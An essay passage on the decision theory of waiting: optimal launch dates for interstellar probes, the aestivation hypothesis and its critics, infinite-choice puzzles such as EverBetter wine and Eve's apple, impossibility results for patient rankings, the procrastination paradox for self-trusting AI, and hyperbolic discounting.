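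A trip of 145 years fits the formula if speed grows by about 0.7 per cent a year. It would grow at that rate if the 1.4 per cent is growth in available energy, because a ship's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed well below the speed of light. On these assumptions, a ship leaving today would take nearly 12,000 years to arrive, compared with 780 years for the best wait and the trip together. Missing the best departure date by a century matters much less, delaying arrival by 44 years if the ship leaves early and 28 years if it leaves late.

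Estimates of the growth rate of travel speed vary widely. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) reports a recalculation by the astrophysicist René Heller, who compared a steam locomotive of 1804, moving at about a metre per second, with the space probe Voyager 1, which is leaving the Solar System at 17 kilometres per second. This implies growth of about 4.6 per cent a year over 211 years, and at that rate a civilisation should stop waiting once the trip takes about 22 years. Readers of the site objected that the trend combines very different machines, and that Voyager 1 reached its speed decades before the end of the period. Growth must also stop as ships approach the speed of light.

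In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy says it is a mistake to wait for a breakthrough instead of steady progress. Kennedy's reason is that overall growth is the sum of progress in many related fields, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change it suddenly.

The wait calculation gives the departure date that leads to the earliest possible arrival. If launching takes almost no resources, every agent with a positive discount rate should leave on that date, whether it discounts at 1 per cent or 10 per cent. An agent that does not discount doesn't value early arrival for its own sake. If it wants as many galaxies as possible and can launch only once, it should wait until a further year adds less than one part in 15 billion to its ships' speed, which could be long after Kennedy's date. If it can launch repeatedly, it might send slow ships now and fast ones later, since it would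 waste only the resources spent on the slow ships if the fast ones overtook them.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that advanced civilisations might expand quickly, secure their resources and then sleep for more than a trillion years. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It would help explain why astronomers see no aliens, since the expansion would be brief and the sleeping civilisations would use hardly any energy.

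The motive is to do more computation with the same energy. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information and releases the resulting heat into surroundings at temperature T must use at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At half the temperature, the same energy can erase twice as many bits. A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and retracing its steps, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse.

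A civilisation could release its heat into the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills the universe and is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools exponentially as space expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will be colder than the radiation associated with the accelerating expansion itself, which sets a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

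If this is right, waiting is worth far more than expanding. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation can reach about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster by spreading at 99 per cent of the speed of light, but can do 10³⁰ times as much computation with each kilogram by waiting. The Earth's mass-energy would eventually power more computation than the observable universe could today.

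The civilisation can stop waiting once the universe reaches its temperature floor. Without the floor, every further delay would allow more computation, and the civilisation might never begin, a problem that Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The gain from waiting grows exponentially, so almost all of it comes in the last few tens of billions of years of the wait, and energy used before then yields very little computation.

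After waking up, the civilisation would still gain by computing slowly. Computing generates heat, and a computer that works quickly stays warmer than its surroundings. When this heating determines the temperature, total computation rises with the fourth root of the time taken, so a civilisation that spreads its energy over 10,000 times as many years gets ten times as much computation. At the lowest temperatures, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing a single bit. Ord warns that hardware may never work reliably in such cold, so the gain of 10³⁰ is an upper bound.

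### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the thermodynamic argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They accept Landauer's principle but deny that a civilisation has to release its heat into the background radiation.

Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else, so the civilisation needs a system that can still take in entropy. A system's negentropy is the difference between its greatest possible entropy and its current entropy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the sky.

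An engine can run on the heat that flows from a large hot rock to a large cold one, and its work can power a machine that moves disorder from the memory into the colder rock. The process can continue until the rocks reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased depends only on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start. Since the process does not involve the background radiation, the civilisation can do it today without giving up any later gain.

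Bennett and colleagues also build a model in which waiting does help. It needs a store that can supply a great deal of energy but absorb almost no disorder, so all the disorder has to go into the sky. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues assumed such a store without noticing. The real universe is full of stars, planets and gas at different temperatures, which can absorb vast amounts of disorder. Until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it, it has no reason to wait.

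At that point a civilisation does gain by being patient. Suppose that its matter has the same temperature as the sky, and the sky then cools to half that temperature, which takes about 12 billion years. A patient civilisation waits for the whole drop and then runs its engine once, while a greedy one runs its engine every time a small difference appears. If the greedy civilisation does so in ten equal steps, it erases only about 8 per cent as many bits as the patient one, and with a hundred steps it erases less than 1 per cent as many. The yield of each step is proportional to the square of the temperature difference, so halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each.

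Even then, the civilisation could avoid waiting if it had spare matter. It could build a large insulated box around some of the background radiation and use the contents to store more of its disorder. The matter available for building boxes limits how much it can store this way, so the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless. Bennett and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies beyond computation, for example to a civilisation that loses energy to friction when arranging matter into giant works of art, and so presumably to one that makes paperclips.

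They do not claim that their model describes the distant future accurately. For example, they treat the background radiation as infinitely large, and they note that dropping this assumption might undermine both their own argument and the one they criticise.

The exchange continued on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog. A reader objected that some heat always leaks, so an erasure made today is permanent and happens at an unfavourable temperature. The reply was that erasing a bit uses the same amount of negentropy at any temperature, so there is no bonus to lose, and the reader accepted having misunderstood the argument. The same reader had also objected that sleeping civilisations are unlikely to be able to recover later the starlight they don't capture now. In *Hidden universal expansion*, the post that announced the hypothesis, one of its proposers acknowledged a related problem, which is that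 sleeping civilisations should have machines gathering gas and stopping stars from drifting out of galaxies, and astronomers might be able to see them at work.

Later writers have mostly treated the gain from waiting as doubtful. Ord repeats the calculation but notes the objection. *Slysh haloes* (2026), which proposes a search for the waste heat of alien computers, summarises the objection and adds that sleepers would still need machinery for monitoring and maintenance. It also describes how a computer could run colder without waiting, by using larger radiators. This would take a great deal of matter instead of time, because a radiator at a hundredth of the temperature needs 100 million times the area to give off the same power. Larger radiators also cannot cool the computer below the present temperature of the sky.

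The thermodynamic objection seems to me decisive for a civilisation in today's universe. 

Until it has used up the temperature differences around it, it has better reasons to gather matter than to sleep.

### How patient a sleeper would have to be

Suppose that the physics held after all and that sleeping for 1.4 trillion years did multiply computation by 10³⁰. The test is the same as for a probe. The sleep is worthwhile if

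r < ln(10³⁰)/(1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year,

or five billionths of 1 per cent. The trip to Andromeda, with the same multiplier, allows a discount rate more than 500,000 times as high. At one part in a billion a year, which is low enough to accept a delay of 10 million years for one percentage point of safety, the sleep would have to multiply computation by about 10⁶⁰⁸.

An agent too impatient for the full sleep would generally reject a shorter one too, because the gain and the delay shrink roughly together. After about 270 billion years, the background radiation will have cooled to a hundred-millionth of a degree. Sandberg and colleagues expect quantum effects to limit further gains in error correction below that temperature. The multiplier is then about 270 million, and the highest acceptable discount rate is 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

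A constant yearly risk of destruction adds to the discount rate, so even a civilisation with no pure time preference needs that risk to be below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that the risk need not stay constant. If the civilisation keeps adding backup copies, even at a slowly falling pace, it can have a positive chance of surviving indefinitely, at least until matter decays. It would also need automatic defences, because a rival that stayed awake could take its resources.

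Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect such patience. A mature civilisation has few dangers left to discount for, and one that sleeps might count only the time it experiences. They also suggest that impatient civilisations never begin projects as long as interstellar colonisation, so only patient ones act on the largest scales. But an agent that discounts at 5 per cent would settle a whole galaxy one star at a time if each hop took only decades and yielded enough to justify the wait. Colonising a galaxy is therefore weak evidence that a civilisation has the discount rate the sleep requires, which is a billion times lower.

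## A wine that improves for ever

The sleeping civilisation has a date to wake up, because the universe eventually stops getting colder. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a case with no such limit, a bottle of EverBetter wine that improves with age and never goes bad. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes his question about when we should drink it. Whichever year the owner picks, the following year would be better. But an owner who always waits another year never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it young. The owner of the paperclip factory faces the same problem when the factory grows faster than the owner discounts and there is no final date.

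Waiting may also use up utility. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which looks for decision problems that could defeat a very capable AI, describes a store of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain. Suppose the store starts at 4 units and upkeep is 1 unit a step. An agent that empties it after ten steps gets 4,096 units after using 10 on upkeep, while one that always prefers to wait another step loses 1 unit a step for ever and gets nothing back.

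### One more day in Hell

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version of the problem called "Trumped". Donald has just arrived in Purgatory, where he will otherwise stay for ever. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, before he has spent any time in Heaven, God offers him two more days there for one more day in Hell. Donald accepts again, and the same thing happens every evening after that.

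The table counts a day in Heaven as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0.

| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All of them | Endless | 0 | Falls without limit |

Stopping after one more deal is always worth one unit more, so Donald is right to prefer each postponement to stopping at once. He is wrong to conclude that he should never stop, because this comparison covers only plans that eventually stop. Accepting every deal is worse than any of those plans.

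The inference seems natural because it works when there are finitely many options. If God had only 100 deals to offer, Donald would do best to keep accepting improvements until he reached the hundredth. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of a pair of green trousers that improves every outfit. If there are finitely many outfits, one is best, and it must include the trousers. The argument relies on there being a best option, and with infinitely many options there may not be one.

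Donald also ignores what he will do later. A day in Hell earns him something only if he eventually stops. The puzzle doesn't specify whether refusing one deal ends the offers, but suppose it does, and that he correctly predicts his own later choices. Then he should accept today's deal if he would stop on some later day, and otherwise refuse it.

No fixed policy passes this test. Suppose he plans to stop on day 100. That is right only if he would never stop once day 100 had passed. But in that case he should stop on day 101 for the same reason, so he should not have stopped on day 100. A policy of never stopping also fails, because someone who knows he will never stop later should stop now.

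### Eve's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues then give a harder puzzle, in which foresight does not help. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, and she values staying there more than any amount of apple. Whatever else she takes, adding piece 1 gets her more apple and doesn't change whether she has taken infinitely many. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

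If Eve must choose all her pieces at once, she can take a large finite number. But if she decides piece by piece, cannot commit herself, and is sure that no choice will influence a later one, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what happens to the other pieces, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

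Some decision theorists would let him refuse, because advisers who think as he does would probably refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because his refusal would not cause theirs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for any series of choices that serves someone badly although each choice seems to serve them well. One could say that such a series is irrational as a whole even if every choice in it is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues answer that a person faces only one decision at a time, so a rule about whole series would give them no reason to do anything differently. In their view Eve is rational but lacks the useful ability to commit herself in advance to a course of action.

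### Committing to a date

Suppose the owner of the wine can hire a butler who will serve it in a year the owner names now and ignore any later instructions. The owner will certainly drink the wine, so the worst outcome is no longer possible. But he still has to name a year, and whichever year he names, the next would be better. The butler replaces an endless series of decisions with a single decision that has infinitely many options, none of which is best.

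The owner therefore cannot choose a year by picking the act with the highest expected utility. He can rank the years, and Arntzenius and colleagues think that a ranking is all decision theory can offer here. Someone who asks for two more years of life chooses better than someone who asks for one, but no request is the best one. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the question of what would make an agent settle on one option to the story of a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey goes to one of them, and the agent will also choose some date, but its utility function does not determine which.

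The owner will also regret his choice. On the evening before the butler serves the wine, the owner would pay to wait another year. His tastes have not changed since he gave the order, so unlike someone who binds himself against a change in preferences, he has to prevent himself from choosing a delay that he still considers an improvement.

Even a very strong commitment may not be enough for Eve. Suppose she resolves to stop after a million pieces, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. Over an endless series, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. The wine problem is easier, because the commitment has to hold only until someone drinks the wine. If the butler has a one-in-ten-million chance of quitting each day, the chance that he quits within a century is about 0.4 per cent.

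### Settling for good enough

The owner could instead decide that a certain quality is good enough and drink the wine when it gets there. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. People often do it, as when a shopper who has found a decent pair of shoes keeps them even though a friend says other shops have better ones.

The shopper, however, has to spend an afternoon looking for the better pair, which may be reason enough to stop. The wine's owner knows that he can get a better wine, without effort or loss, by leaving the bottle where it is. He must turn that option down when the wine reaches his threshold. He also needs a way to set the threshold, and any reason for choosing a quality of 100 over 99 is equally a reason for choosing 101 over 100.

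In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) later argued that real agents should not look for optimal plans. He gives the example of an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is slightly better, but delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that. Almost any plan has a better competitor, because the robot can nearly always add something useful to it.

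Pollock proposes that an agent should act on the best overall plan it has found so far and change the plan whenever a change raises its expected utility. He distinguishes this from satisficing, in which the agent settles for its first acceptable plan. His rule is sensible for the robot, which has to act before it has thought of everything, but it brings back the original problem with the wine. "Drink it next year" improves on "drink it this year", so the agent changes its plan every year and never drinks. A satisficing agent would drink the wine because it ignores improvements to an acceptable plan.

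### Discounting, or a world that ends

If the wine's quality after t years is t, and the owner discounts at rate r, drinking it in year t is worth te^(−rt). This is greatest at t = 1/r, so he should drink it after 20 years at a rate of 5 per cent and after 1,000 years at 0.1 per cent. Any positive rate gives him a best date, but if the quality grows exponentially, the discount rate has to be higher than the growth rate for there to be one, as with the factory.

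Discounting also gives Donald a reason to leave Hell. He spends his days in Hell before his days in Heaven, so each extra deal delays all his time in Heaven. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, he should stay in Hell for almost four years and then spend almost eight in Heaven. Staying in Hell for more than about 9.4 years would be worse than refusing the first deal. With a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, he should stay in Hell for about 200 years.

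These dates depend entirely on the discount rate. A person who really cares less about later pleasures has good reason to follow these dates. If an agent is patient and adopts a discount rate only to avoid waiting for ever, its choice of rate is as arbitrary as a choice of date, and the rate will also distort all its other decisions about time.

Knowing when the world will end solves the problem even for agents who are not impatient. If the world lasts 30,000 days, Donald should accept 10,000 deals and leave himself 20,000 days to enjoy the reward. The owner of the wine should drink it on the last evening. Both still wait a very long time, and both have to be sure about the ending. If the owner thinks there is one chance in a million that the world never ends, planning to drink the wine in year t is worth at least t/1,000,000. That value rises without limit, so he again has no best year to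 drink it.

### A ceiling on utility

These problems can arise even when utility has a ceiling. Suppose the quality of EverBetter wine after t years is t/(t + 1), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. The wine still improves every year, and never drinking it is still worth 0. The ceiling makes it easier to settle for good enough, since the owner can secure 99 per cent of the highest conceivable value by drinking the wine in year 99, but there is still no best date to drink it. Donald's deals also remain a trap if his utility rises towards a ceiling with each deal, provided that staying in Hell for ever is worse than stopping.

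A ceiling does make a difference when waiting is risky. Suppose an agent has enough steel for a million paperclips and can turn it all into clips at any time. The stock grows by 10 per cent a year, but the agent faces a hazard of 1 per cent a year of losing everything. If utility equals the number of clips, expected utility grows by 9 per cent a year for as long as the agent waits, so it keeps waiting and almost certainly loses everything eventually. The chance that any steel is left after 1,000 years is only one in 22,000.

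With the bounded utility function n/(n + 1,000,000), the agent should stop when its utility reaches 1 − h/g, where h is the hazard rate and g is the growth rate. Here it should stop after 22 years, at a utility of 0.9, or nine million clips. Without the hazard, h is zero and the agent waits for ever, as before. So bounding the utility function makes the agent stop only if there is also a hazard or a discount rate.

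*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) examines the same choice between a larger reward and a safer one. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years on it by ten if the man accepts a 0.1 per cent lower chance that it works, and then repeats the offer. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the man dies that night.

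Each trade looks excellent. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must do at least one of three things. It can recommend giving up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous, which they call recklessness. It can sometimes refuse a tiny increase in risk however much the reward grows, which they call timidity. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility is bounded.

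Timidity also has odd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas point out that distant events that the agent can't affect may change what it should do. Suppose an agent with the utility function above can have a million clips for certain or an even chance of five million. If no other clips exist, it takes the million, which has a utility of 0.5, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.42. If 100 million clips already exist in a distant galaxy, it takes the gamble. Its utility is then so close to the ceiling that a few million more clips hardly change how much each one is worth, so it prefers the option that gives more clips on average.

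Arntzenius and colleagues would ban unbounded utility only as a last resort. They imagine a Methuselah who prefers any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, if the extension is long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them.

One version of the problem does depend on unbounded utility. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but every actual prize is finite. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes an agent that has just won and can give up its winnings, plus a fee, to play again. It always does, because the infinite expectation exceeds any prize it has won, so it goes on paying and never keeps a prize. If the utility of prizes has a ceiling, the game's expected utility is finite and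 a good enough prize will be worth keeping.

### Benefits that never stop

The owner of the wine enjoys it once, whereas a paperclip factory can produce every year for ever. If the agent doesn't discount, most plans for running the factory have infinite totals, so we can't rank them by their totals. In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing running totals instead. One plan overtakes another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always higher.

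Suppose plan A yields one clip a year, while plan B yields nothing for three years and then two clips a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running total, plan A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Running total, plan B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Plan B's total output equals the other plan's in year 6 and exceeds it from year 7 onwards, so Plan B is better, although both plans yield infinitely many clips. This comparison doesn't discount later clips, and it counts the three empty years in full.

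The overtaking criterion does not determine when the owner of a growing factory should stop investing. At 10 per cent annual growth, a factory that starts making clips ten years later than another catches up in total output about 16 years after the first one starts. Every later starting date therefore overtakes every earlier one, and never starting is worse than any of them. The agent can rank its plans, but no plan is best.

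Some pairs of plans also have no ranking. If one yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the lead in the running total changes every year and neither overtakes the other. The ranking also depends on the order of the years. A plan that yields a clip every second year overtakes one that yields a clip every third year, even though either plan could be rearranged into the other, since both have infinitely many years with a clip and infinitely many without.

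Economists have proved that some compromise of this sort is unavoidable. In 1960 Koopmans considered an agent that assigns a number to every endless stream of outcomes. He assumed that small changes to a stream change its number only slightly, that the first outcome can affect the number, and that best and worst streams exist. He also assumed that if two streams begin with the same outcome, the agent ranks them as it would if that outcome were dropped and all the others came one step earlier. Under these and some related conditions, Koopmans proved that the agent must be impatient in at least some cases, preferring to have the better of two successive outcomes first. If the agent's ranking of outcomes on any group of dates also doesn't depend on what happens on the other dates, the number must be a discounted sum with a constant factor below 1.

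Peter Diamond published a more direct result in 1965. He showed that no complete ranking of endless streams can meet three conditions together:

- Swapping the outcomes of two dates makes no difference.
- Improving one date and worsening none makes a stream better.
- If a series of streams comes ever closer to some stream at all dates at once, and each of them is at least as good as a stream A, then the stream they approach is at least as good as A.

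An example shows the conflict. Suppose A has an outcome of 1 at the first date and every fraction from 0 to 1 somewhere among its later dates. Suppose B is the same, except that its first outcome is 0. A is better than B by the condition about improvements.

Rearrange A by moving a 0 to the first date, putting 1/100 where the 0 was, putting 2/100 where the 1/100 was, and continuing until the 1 from the first date ends up where 99/100 was. This takes finitely many swaps, so the new stream is exactly as good as A. It differs from B by at most 1/100 at any date, and steps of a thousandth or a millionth bring it even closer to B. B must therefore be at least as good as A, which contradicts the previous result.

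All the outcomes in this example lie between 0 and 1, so capping what each date can contribute does not help. A discounting agent avoids the problem because it cares which date gets the 1. The overtaking criterion meets the first two conditions but leaves some streams unranked.

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra strengthened Diamond's result by dropping the condition about closeness. They showed that no numerical function of endless streams can meet the other two conditions, treating every date equally and responding to every improvement. A perfectly patient agent with an endless future may have a ranking of its options, but it cannot have a utility function over all such streams that meets both conditions.

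None of this shows that impatience is reasonable. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that the date of a benefit doesn't matter can drop the condition about closeness, which is more a mathematical convenience than a moral principle, and accept that some futures cannot be compared.

### The donor who always invests

In the philanthropist's paradox, a donor faces the same problem as the owner of the wine. Suppose her fund doubles every fifty years and a pound always does the same amount of good. If she doesn't discount, giving in 200 years does sixteen times as much good as giving now. She leaves the fund to trustees and tells them to spend it when it will do the most good. Each year they find that it would do more good later, so nobody ever receives anything.

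The paradox disappears if the cost of doing good rises as fast as the fund. It also disappears if the fund becomes large enough to solve every problem that money can solve, because further growth is then useless. The donor can reach that limit and stop waiting, whereas the wine's owner only approaches the wine's ceiling. If the problems grow faster than the fund, the donor has to set a date for giving or rely on the end of the world to limit the wait. She may also have ordinary reasons to give sooner, such as doubts about her trustees or unusually good opportunities now.

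A donor who cares only about people alive at the time of the decision has a further difficulty. Suppose that the people alive today die off evenly over a century, and that a gift's value to her is proportional to the share of them still living. The best date is then about 28 years away, when a gift does 6 per cent more good than it would now. But many new people will be alive by then, and if she counts them too, the best date will again be about 28 years away. The money eventually goes to people she gave no weight when she set it aside. Unlike the owner of the wine, she always has a best date, but it moves because the people she cares about change.

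### Leaving the task to a successor

An agent can also put something off for ever even when waiting brings no gain. Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2013 note as the procrastination paradox. One version has an endless row of agents, each with a button. An agent gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses its button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses unless it can prove that a later one will.

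The first agent reasons that the second will refrain from pressing the button only if it has proved that some later agent will press it. The first agent trusts the second's proofs, so it concludes that either the second agent or a later one will press the button, and that it need not do so itself. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so on without end. As a result, nobody presses the button, because every agent is sure that a later one will.

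The agents' mistake is about what will happen. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's confidence, and no agent has a reason that does not depend on a later one. Unbounded utility is not the problem, since utility here is always 0 or 1. Nor is the lack of a best option, since the first agent could press the button at once and get the full value.

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar case without proofs. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. They say that if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to.

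*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the problem for an AI that can rewrite itself and so must decide whether to trust its future versions. In the paper's formal-logic model, a simple way of granting this trust leads to the procrastination paradox. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Agents that share a system and trust its proofs about the button in this way can therefore prove that someone will press the button, whatever they actually do.

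If the agent withholds this trust, it runs into what Fallenstein and Soares call the Löbian obstacle, and it cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself. A compromise is to let each agent trust only successors that use a weaker system than its own. If the first agent's system is a hundred levels above the weakest, the chain of trust ends after a hundred steps, and the last agent presses the button because it has no successor it can trust. But this limit is a serious drawback for an AI that is meant to go on improving itself.

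*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. The Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. But reasoning with probabilities does not by itself ensure that any agent presses the button. Each agent can assign a probability of 1 to a later press because the next agent does, and these beliefs are consistent even if no agent ever presses it.

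An agent could instead assume that anything it does not do now will never be done. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* applies this assumption to a sender that must get one bit of information to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. A sender that could leave the task to a later round might do so for ever, but under the assumption it sends the bit in every round. The same assumption would make the first agent press its button. It prevents the worst outcome, but the agent loses everything it could have gained by waiting. The owner of EverBetter wine would drink it on the first evening, and Donald would refuse even the first deal.

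Discounting gives the first agent a reason to press now. If a press loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, pressing now is worth 1 and leaving it to the next agent is worth at most 0.99. More generally, the paradox should not arise if events far enough in the future have almost no effect on utility. But an agent with such a utility function must also hold that a flourishing civilisation that lasts long enough before dying out is almost as good as one that never ends.

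## An agent that disagrees with its later self

The discounting agents so far have used a constant rate, so each could make a plan and rely on itself to carry it out. An agent whose discount rate depends on the length of the delay often cannot. The best-known curve of this kind is hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit of size A that arrives after a delay D has a present value of

V = A/(1 + kD).

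The discount rate at delay D is k/(1 + kD). With k = 1 per year, the rate is 100 per cent a year at zero delay, 9 per cent at a delay of ten years and 1 per cent at 99 years.

Suppose an agent with k = 1 can have 100 units in ten years or 150 units in eleven. The table shows how it values the two options as time passes.

| Year of the decision | Value of 100 units in year 10 | Value of 150 units in year 11 |
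| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 |

The agent plans to wait for the 150 units, but when year 10 arrives it takes the 100, even though it has learned nothing new. An agent with a constant discount factor compares 100 with 150γ at every date, so it never changes its mind. Many people do change their minds as the date approaches. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites experiments in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

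Economists often use a simpler curve, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson introduced to economics. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is a single penalty on all delayed rewards. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, 150 units next year are worth 85.5 now, so the agent prefers to take 100 now. If the choice is between 100 units in year 10 and 150 in year 11, the penalty applies to both and cancels out, so the agent prefers the 150. It switches to the 100 only when that reward becomes immediate.

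### A plan to invest for ten years

Suppose an agent with k = 1 has 100 units of resources that grow by 50 per cent a year. It can spend them all on any one date up to year 10. At the start, spending immediately is worth 100, while waiting ten years yields 5,767 units, which are worth 524, so the agent plans to wait. In year 6 it still prefers waiting, but only by about 1 per cent. In year 7 it has 1,709 units, and waiting three more years is worth only 5,767/4 = 1,442, so it spends everything immediately.

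Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, calls someone who doesn't foresee such changes of mind a spendthrift. Spendthrifts can also waste what they have paid for. For example, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), an agent buys a gym membership because it plans to exercise, but then prefers to go home.

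According to Strotz, an agent that foresees the problem has two strategies. It can commit itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Strotz calls the second strategy consistent planning.

In this example, consistent planning gives a poor result. Waiting one year multiplies the resources by 1.5 but halves their weight, so in year 9 the agent would spend at once. In year 8 it expects that waiting would only mean spending in year 9, so it spends in year 8 instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agent spends at the start.

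| Agent | Year of spending | Units spent | Value at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not foresee its change of mind | 7 | 1,709 | 214 |
| Foresees it but cannot commit | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Foresees it and commits | 10 | 5,767 | 524 |

An agent that foresees its own weakness ends up with less than one that does not. The agent with foresight would give up as much as 81 per cent of the final 5,767 units for a reliable way to bind itself.

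Strotz concluded that a consistent planner acts like an exponential discounter whose rate is that of its own curve at zero delay, here 100 per cent a year. This holds in this example but not in general. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that with logarithmic utility, an agent that foresees its changes of mind saves exactly as much as one that doesn't. If the benefit of extra spending falls faster than under logarithmic utility, foresight increases saving. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, agents with foresight still save less than exponential discounters, according to the review in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). The review also describes a standard growth model in which the game between an agent's successive selves has a continuum of possible equilibria, so foresight alone does not determine how much the agent saves.

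Strotz saw many examples of commitment in ordinary life. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he took his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest. He thought people would commit themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. An agent that locks up its resources for ten years, for example, cannot use them if a better opportunity appears in the third year.

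It is also unclear why the earlier self should prevail. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he doubted that one could say which should be sovereign. He tentatively suggested trusting a person's judgement about future dates as long as none of them is close. This favours the 150 units in year 11, since the person choosing them faces no immediate temptation.

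### Which discount curves are consistent

Hyperbolic discounting violates stationarity, a condition that Koopmans (1960) used to derive impatience in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. Stationarity means that delaying two options by the same amount of time does not change which one the agent prefers. If the agent prefers 150 units in eleven years to 100 in ten, it must also prefer 150 in one year to 100 now. The agent makes both comparisons today, so stationarity alone does not determine what it will prefer later.

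*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates stationarity from time invariance and time consistency. Preferences are time-invariant if the agent uses the same discount curve whenever it decides, measuring delays from that date. They are time-consistent if the agent ranks the same dated options in the same way at every decision date. Any two of the three properties imply the third. A hyperbolic discounter that measures delays from each decision date is time-invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time-consistent.

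To adapt an example from Strotz, someone whose birthday is in ten days may prefer a glass of champagne that day to a larger glass in eleven days, but prefer the larger, later glass when choosing between two consecutive days next week. This violates stationarity, but their preference about the birthday need never change. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example with wine and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

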